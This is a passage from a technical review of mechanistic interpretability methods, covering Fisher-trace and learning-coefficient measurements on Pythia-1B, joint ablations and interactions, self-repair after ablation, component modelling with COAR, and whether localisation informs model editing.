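The three-eigenvalue example levels off at 1.5, but the estimates for Pythia-1B kept growing, about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶. The components have eigenvalues of all sizes with no clear gap, so the number of constrained directions depends on the chosen cutoff. Ji and colleagues used the estimate at τr² = 10⁶ as their count.

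Estimating the eigenvalues takes 128 Hessian-vector products per component and checkpoint, while an ablation takes one forward pass on the same inputs, so this kind of geometric analysis doesn't save compute as attribution patching does. It may have the advantage of letting researchers learn something about a component without choosing a replacement for its output.

### Fisher trace and causal effect

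At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimate of the learning coefficient ranked the components much as zero-ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. Ji and colleagues obtained this estimate with a more careful sampler than SGLD, at a setting where τr² was only 10. The estimate's rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so the result is about total curvature and hardly tests the learning coefficient separately.

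A more demanding comparison follows each component over training. The team measured the changes in its geometry and its causal effect (the KL divergence after zero-ablation) from one checkpoint to the next. They then computed partial rank correlations between the two sets of changes, controlling for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. They used six checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 for the comparison.

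The table gives median correlations. The last two columns pair each component's geometry with a different causal effect, to test whether the relation is specific to the component:

| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | With the median component's effect | With a random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
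| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive for 97% of components, and the researchers found almost the same value when they retested 33 components on new strings. But a component's trace predicted the median effect in the model about as well as it predicted the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend shared across the model. Some of the relation is specific to individual components, since for 82% of them the trace correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with the effects of other components.

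The correlation is also weaker for levels than for changes. With the same adjustments, the median correlation between a component's trace and its causal effect at the same checkpoint was only 0.15.

A component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network as well as on the component's own weights. The team built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints to find out what changes the trace. Later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the changes, earlier parts for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%. A rise in the trace is therefore poor evidence that the component itself has learned something.

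### Measures specific to a component

The gain Fisher tracked each component's own causal effect almost perfectly and had little relation to the effects of other components. Controlling for the gain Fisher left almost no correlation between the Fisher trace and ablation. However, zero-ablation is the same intervention as scaling the output with g = −1. If K were exactly quadratic in g, the ablation effect would be half the gain Fisher, and the two would rank components identically. The 0.97 therefore shows that curvature near the trained model predicts the order of effects even under complete removal. This makes the gain Fisher a good second-order approximation to zero-ablation, but not independent evidence for the learning coefficient. Ji and colleagues value it because it needs no replacement value, although the scaling still moves the output along a line through zero.

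The count comes closest to the learning coefficient. It correlated moderately with causal effect outside the circuit but almost not at all inside it, for both heads and MLPs, so it is least informative about the components that researchers would most want to follow. Ji and colleagues explain this difference as the s(u + v) example suggests. Once a circuit component has formed, its influence grows along directions that the data already constrain. This growth increases the trace but hardly changes the number of constrained directions.

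The rows of the table are not fully comparable because, for the gain Fisher and the count, the team also controlled for the Fisher trace, which accounts for much of the shared trend. This adjustment could explain part of why these two measures look more specific. The 0.09 for circuit components therefore describes what the count adds to the trace, not how well the count would do alone.

### What the quartic term adds

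If the Fisher matrix determined the whole estimate, singular learning theory would add little to ordinary curvature. To look for more, Ji and colleagues averaged K over random changes of size r. A change and its opposite are equally likely, so the cubic terms cancel and the first correction is of fourth order:

average K = Ar² + Br⁴ + …, with A = ½ × the trace of F

If K = ½u² + cu⁴ for a single weight u, the Fisher information is 1 for every value of c, but the average of K is ½r² + 3cr⁴. With r = 0.1 and c = 1, the quartic term raises this average from 0.005 to 0.0053, or by 6%.

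In Pythia-1B, the correction was much smaller where the predictions stayed intact. For the 33 components tested at τr² = 10⁴, it typically made up 0.03% of the estimate. It also did not identify important components, as the correlation between B and causal effect was −0.24 for levels and −0.07 for changes.

B did predict the results of the SGLD sweep that had moved the weights too far (partial correlation 0.50), while the Fisher trace and the gain Fisher did not. Beyond curvature, such a sampler therefore largely measures how the loss behaves far from the trained weights, and this behaviour also follows a trend that most components share. The sweep was still not pure noise, because its estimates correlated with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the model (0.46), which none of the local measures did. This held only for levels, and the correlation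 between changes was 0.02.

### Joint ablations

Ablating heads one at a time can greatly underestimate their joint effect, as happened with the eight heads of layer 0. At training step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the logit difference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. By the final step, 143,000, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The intact model's logit difference was almost the same at both steps, even though the heads' individual effects had changed a lot.

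Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects. The correlation between the summed traces and the heads' joint ablation effect was 0.03. Measuring the geometry of all eight heads together gave an estimate of 3.90, while the separate estimates summed to 4.14. The quadratic formula predicts a joint estimate lower than the sum when heads constrain some of the same directions, as u and v do in the strip example. The joint ablation effect, however, was larger than the sum of the separate effects, so the gap between the geometric estimates can't be used to infer how much more damage a joint ablation does.

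The Fisher matrix can miss an interaction between two components entirely. Suppose a and b are changes in the strength of the two components' outputs, and the logits contain the term κab. The first derivatives of this term are zero at a = b = 0, so it doesn't change the Fisher matrix there. In an example with eight possible tokens, Ji and colleagues show that removing both components (a = b = −1) adds log cosh κ to the sum of their separate effects. This is 0 for κ = 0 and 1.32 for κ = 2.

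To detect such terms, the team measured an interaction curvature for pairs of components, which is the part of the mixed second derivative of the response map that neither component's own response can produce. They compared it with how far the effect of ablating both components departed from additivity, after subtracting what a model with linear logits would predict. Over training, the median partial correlation for 43 pairs from the circuit was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference was consistent, but a correlation of 0.16 is far too weak to identify which components interact. The result also depends heavily on one group, because 28 of the 43 circuit pairs came from the eight heads of layer 0.

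### One model and a partly learned task

All these results come from one model and one artificial task that it has only partly learned. At the final checkpoint, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the tested positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

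The agreement was much weaker on brackets in natural text, where the correlation between geometry and zero-ablation at the final checkpoint was 0.16, compared with 0.64 on the artificial strings. The natural-text test had only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for such text. Measuring every weight change on the same absolute scale, instead of relative to the typical size of weights in the same matrix, raised the correlations to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

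The circuit also changed during training. In a version of the task with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 contributed clearly at step 1,000, but removing it at the final step slightly improved the logit difference. A second head in that layer was prominent at step 3,000 but had stopped helping by step 32,000. The 26 components form the finished model's circuit, so comparing them with the other components at earlier checkpoints may include some that did not yet have their final roles.

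## What a local measurement shows about a causal mechanism

The bracket study in Pythia-1B established its circuit with several kinds of intervention, because no single experiment settles whether a component is responsible for a behaviour. "Responsible" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about a component | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|
| It has an isolated effect | Patch it alone and measure the change in M |
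| It is necessary | Give it its source value in a run that shows the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour fails |
| It belongs to a set that suffices | Patch everything outside the set and see whether the behaviour survives, then drop the component from the set and test again |
| It computes a named variable | Patch it from many source runs and check that the output changes as the variable's new value implies |

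Attribution patching estimates only the isolated effect. In causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing how a cause produces its effect, this is called the total effect, as opposed to the direct effect, which bypasses all later components.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, lists zero-ablation as a measure of removal, separate from noising, which tests necessity, and denoising, which tests sufficiency.

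Sufficiency is easy to over-interpret, because restoring one component's activation can recover a behaviour that also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to promote "Prize". The intact model needs both, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its stored activation already reflects the head's output. If "Peace" is still corrupted, denoising only the head does not restore the answer.

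Saying that a component belongs to a sufficient set is also a weak claim by itself, because adding irrelevant components to such a set leaves it sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set. The test in the table therefore ends by dropping the component.

### Testing for a named variable

Causal abstraction makes the fourth claim precise. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, with far fewer variables in the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a valid abstraction if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same values as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

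*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It extends the theory from interventions that replace a mechanism to those that transform one mechanism into another, and uses it to describe activation patching, causal mediation analysis, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms.

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, gives the usual reason for preferring this to replacing activations with zeros or averages: either replacement can take the model too far from activations it could really have.

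Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one component stores the sum of the first two. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6. If the researcher is right, patching the component should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the component stores only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The component has an isolated effect in both cases, but only an output of 12 fits the hypothesis.

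The choice of inputs also matters. If the first two numbers were equal in every test, a component that doubled the first number would look the same as one that added the two. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, makes this objection using an abstraction that is correct when two binary inputs are both 0 or both 1, but wrong on (1, 0). The post rejects limiting the abstraction to matching inputs, because the goal is to understand how the algorithm works and perhaps use that to predict its outputs. Researchers therefore need source runs that vary the candidate variables independently.

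### Exact derivatives on logic gates

Much of the earlier discussion concerned numerical error in the estimates. A derivative with no error at all can still mislead, as two small functions show. Let a and b be the activations of two components, each 0 or 1 in the unpatched runs. An AND gate outputs ab, and an OR gate outputs a + b − ab. Each patch in the table moves one or both inputs between 0 and 1, and M is the gate's output:

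| Gate and patch | Gradient estimate for each input | True effect of patching each input alone | Sum of the two | True effect of patching both | Off-diagonal Hessian term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, (0,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| AND, (1,1) to (0,0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| OR, (0,0) to (1,1) | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| OR, (1,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both gates are linear in either input while the other stays fixed, so the gradient predicts every single patch exactly. The sum of the single effects is wrong every time. The difference is always

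δ_a δ_b · ∂²M/∂a∂b

which is what the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian contribute to the Taylor expansion. The mixed derivative is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Because the gates have no terms above second order, adding this one term makes the prediction exact.

The two rows with single effects of zero, denoising an AND gate and noising an OR gate, are the cases Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Zero is the correct isolated effect in both, but it would be wrong to conclude that the output doesn't depend on these inputs.

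Averaging the gradients from the two ends, the shortcut that worked nearly as well as EAP-IG, gives ½ for each input of either gate. The scores therefore no longer distinguish an AND gate, which needs both inputs, from an OR gate, which needs only one.

Patching an input alone can have no effect whether all inputs start at 0 or all start at 1. An example is b in "a AND (b OR c)", which can be written as M = a(b + c − bc). With all inputs at 0, patching b alone does nothing because a is off. With all inputs at 1, it does nothing because c is still on. The gradient with respect to b is also zero at both endpoints, but averaging it along the straight line between them gives b a score of 1/6, compared with 2/3 for a. This is a reason to use intermediate points even when the gradients at the endpoints correctly predict the effect of every single-input patch.

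### The cost of measuring interactions

Measuring every pairwise interaction to look for the missing information is impractical when a model is divided into many components, because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable for one prompt. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) studies a vision transformer divided into 82,944 components, which form 3.4 billion pairs. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching every pair would take more than a year for a single image.

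Second derivatives reduce the work of measuring how components interact. A Hessian-vector product for one component's patch direction gives its mixed derivatives with all the others, so one second backward pass per component covers every pair. But these derivatives describe the interactions only near the base run, and in Pythia-1B such measurements only weakly predicted the results of joint ablations.

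Testing pairs may not be enough either. For a three-input AND gate, M = abc, every first and second derivative is zero when all the inputs are 0, and M rises from 0 to 1 only when all three are patched. The number of groups to test grows quickly with their size, so researchers need some other reason to suspect a group before they test it.

### Self-repair after ablation

Real models contain redundancy much like that of the OR gate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

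For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of ablating a layer was larger than the total effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. Later parts of the model had changed in ways that made up for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

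Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 Small has backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

A toy model shows why ablation alone is hard to interpret. Suppose a component outputs x = u, and the final output is x plus a later component's response. If the later component always outputs −x, the final output is 0 with or without x. If it instead outputs 0 when x is intact and u when x is set to zero, the final output is u both times. Removing x has no total effect in either case, but in the second, the intact model's whole output comes from x.

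McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is then the original layer or the circuit that takes over. They suggest that the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event, may help answer this.

### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

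Heads in several model families showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation. If S and S′ are its divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains is scaled up. If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% increase in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

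Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication because the amount varies so much. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they ablated the head with activations from other text, and on 100% when they used zeros.

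This kind of repair needs no backup mechanism, and an ordinary gradient includes it to first order. Methods that hold the divisor constant, such as RelP and attribution graphs, leave it out. They can score a head differently from attribution patching even if both calculations are correct, because the two approaches predict the head's effect under different conditions.

Some of the repair also comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a list of "repair neurons" from one prompt is unlikely to apply to another.

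Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it distorts circuit searches. A few components matter far more than the rest, and they may still rank highest even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. Searches are more likely to miss borderline components. On some tokens the logit rose after an ablation, which would make a helpful head look harmful.

### Layers that correct each other

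Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, what each layer added tended to point partly opposite to what the layer just before it had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

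The effect was absent in GPT-2, the model family on which researchers have tested many of the methods in the earlier sections. Good results on GPT-2 are therefore little evidence of how well a method works when this kind of correction occurs.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when it was doubled. When they removed it, some layers, mostly early ones, instead wrote in the direction of the missing contribution.

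They then used the next layer's Jacobian J to find which directions that layer corrects. If adding a small vector Δ makes the layer output an extra λΔ, the stream ends up with (1 + λ)Δ. The layer cancels the addition when λ is −1 and amplifies it by half when λ is 0.5. Along the main directions of the earlier layer's output, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 where correction was active, and around 0 where it was not. The next layer therefore removes some of the earlier layer's output and strengthens other parts, instead of shrinking everything evenly.

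Patrawala and colleagues calculated these values from the symmetrised Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, which describes only the part of the response that lies along Δ. A λ of −1 therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded the information. For example, if adding (1, 0) makes a layer output (−1, −2), λ is −1 because the layer has cancelled the addition, but it has also written a new vector, (0, −2), that is twice as long and at right angles to the addition.

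They also tested how far the Jacobian could be trusted by scaling the earlier layer's contribution and comparing the next layer's actual response with the linear prediction, using 46 Jacobians. For changes of less than 10%, the error was consistently around 5% of the response. They tested changes of up to 50%, but ablating the contribution changes it by 100%. Scaling also keeps the contribution's direction the same, whereas a patch from another prompt usually adds something in a new direction.

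### Linear models fitted to joint ablations

A tangent is one way to get a linear description of a model. Shah and colleagues fit one to the results of many large interventions instead, an approach they call component modelling. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works as follows for one input:

1. Choose a random set of components, such as 10% of them, ablate them together and record the output.
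2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different sets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were left intact.

Each component's coefficient is its score, and the predicted output after any ablation is a constant plus the scores of the remaining components. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two others that also sum one score per component. One used the exact effect of ablating each component alone, and the other used a first-order estimate of that effect. The estimate works like attribution patching, but with changes to weights instead of activations.

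They tested the predictions on new random sets in three image classifiers, ablating 10% of the components in the first and 5% in the others. The figures are average correlations between predicted and actual outputs:

| Model | Components | First-order estimate | Exact single ablations | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
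| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The gap between the first two methods comes from error in the derivative. Exact single ablations have no such error, so their gap to COAR reflects interactions that single ablations cannot measure. On the two ResNets, this second gap is about as large as the first or larger. Even a perfect version of attribution patching would therefore predict poorly what happens when many components are ablated together.

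If both inputs to each gate start at 1 and each is set to zero independently with probability p, the fitted score is 1 − p for each AND input and p for each OR input. With p = 0.1 the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and with p = 0.5 they are all 0.5. As p approaches zero, they approach the single-ablation effects of 1 and 0. COAR can therefore reveal redundant components that single ablations miss, but its scores depend on how much of the model the researcher ablates at once. When the test sets for ResNet-18 contained 15% of the components instead of 10%, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

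Kramár and colleagues also estimated scores from random subsets, but they wanted isolated effects, so they treated the interactions as bias. Shah and colleagues want the score to include the average influence of those interactions.

COAR used 50,000 joint ablations for ResNet-18 and 200,000 for the vision transformer. That is far fewer than one per pair of components, but 22 and 2.4 times as many as ablating each component once would take. Each component still gets only one number, so the linear model has no term for interactions between components. For the AND gate with p = 0.5, the best linear fit predicts 0.75 when both inputs are on, but the true output is 1.

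### Localisation and editing

Many researchers check a localisation by editing the place it identifies, assuming that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly.

Causal Tracing, a form of denoising, locates a fact by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, restoring the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returns. ROME edits the fact by changing one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the assumption were right, ROME edits would work best in layers with large Causal Tracing effects.

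The study found that larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. The relation was closest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, the editing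 task most like the tracing experiment.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Causal Tracing would then show where the information is during a normal run, while an edit elsewhere could override it, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They also defend tracing as useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. Localisation may therefore have helped to choose the position of the edit, though it did not help to choose the layer.

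Later evidence challenges the reverse inference, that a behaviour is encoded wherever an edit successfully changes it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training methods to find the best edit at a given location. In an example where the editing evidence for a location looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. To support a claim of localisation, a researcher would at least have to show that equally well-optimised edits elsewhere do worse.

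Attribution can still guide edits if it measures the effect of the same kind of change that the edit makes. Shah and colleagues used COAR scores, which predict the effects of ablations, to choose components to ablate. They report that this could correct individual errors or make a classifier forget a class. Causal Tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation, which is a different operation from writing a new fact into the weights.

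### Screening and explanation

If researchers use derivatives only to decide what to patch, as Nanda proposed, it doesn't matter much why a component's score is high. But the gates show that patching the top-scoring components one at a time is not enough. To find redundant components, researchers need to take gradients at more than one point and then intervene on groups of components as well. For "a AND (b OR c)", they would have to noise b and c together to learn that the output depends on them.

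Local linearity is arguably also part of the explanation. Finding that a layer cancels any small addition along one direction and amplifies additions along another describes what the layer does to its input, which a ranking of components would not reveal. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that sums of fixed scores predict the effects of many joint ablations fairly well, even though the networks are highly nonlinear. The sums are a convenient approximation, but their accuracy is also a fact about how the components combine.

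A linear explanation of this kind should come with the range over which it has been checked, because different mechanisms can have the same linear approximation at a point. At (1,1), the AND gate ab and the sum a + b − 1 both output 1 and have the same gradient. They also agree when either input alone is set to zero. They differ when both inputs are set to zero, where the gate outputs 0 and the sum outputs −1.
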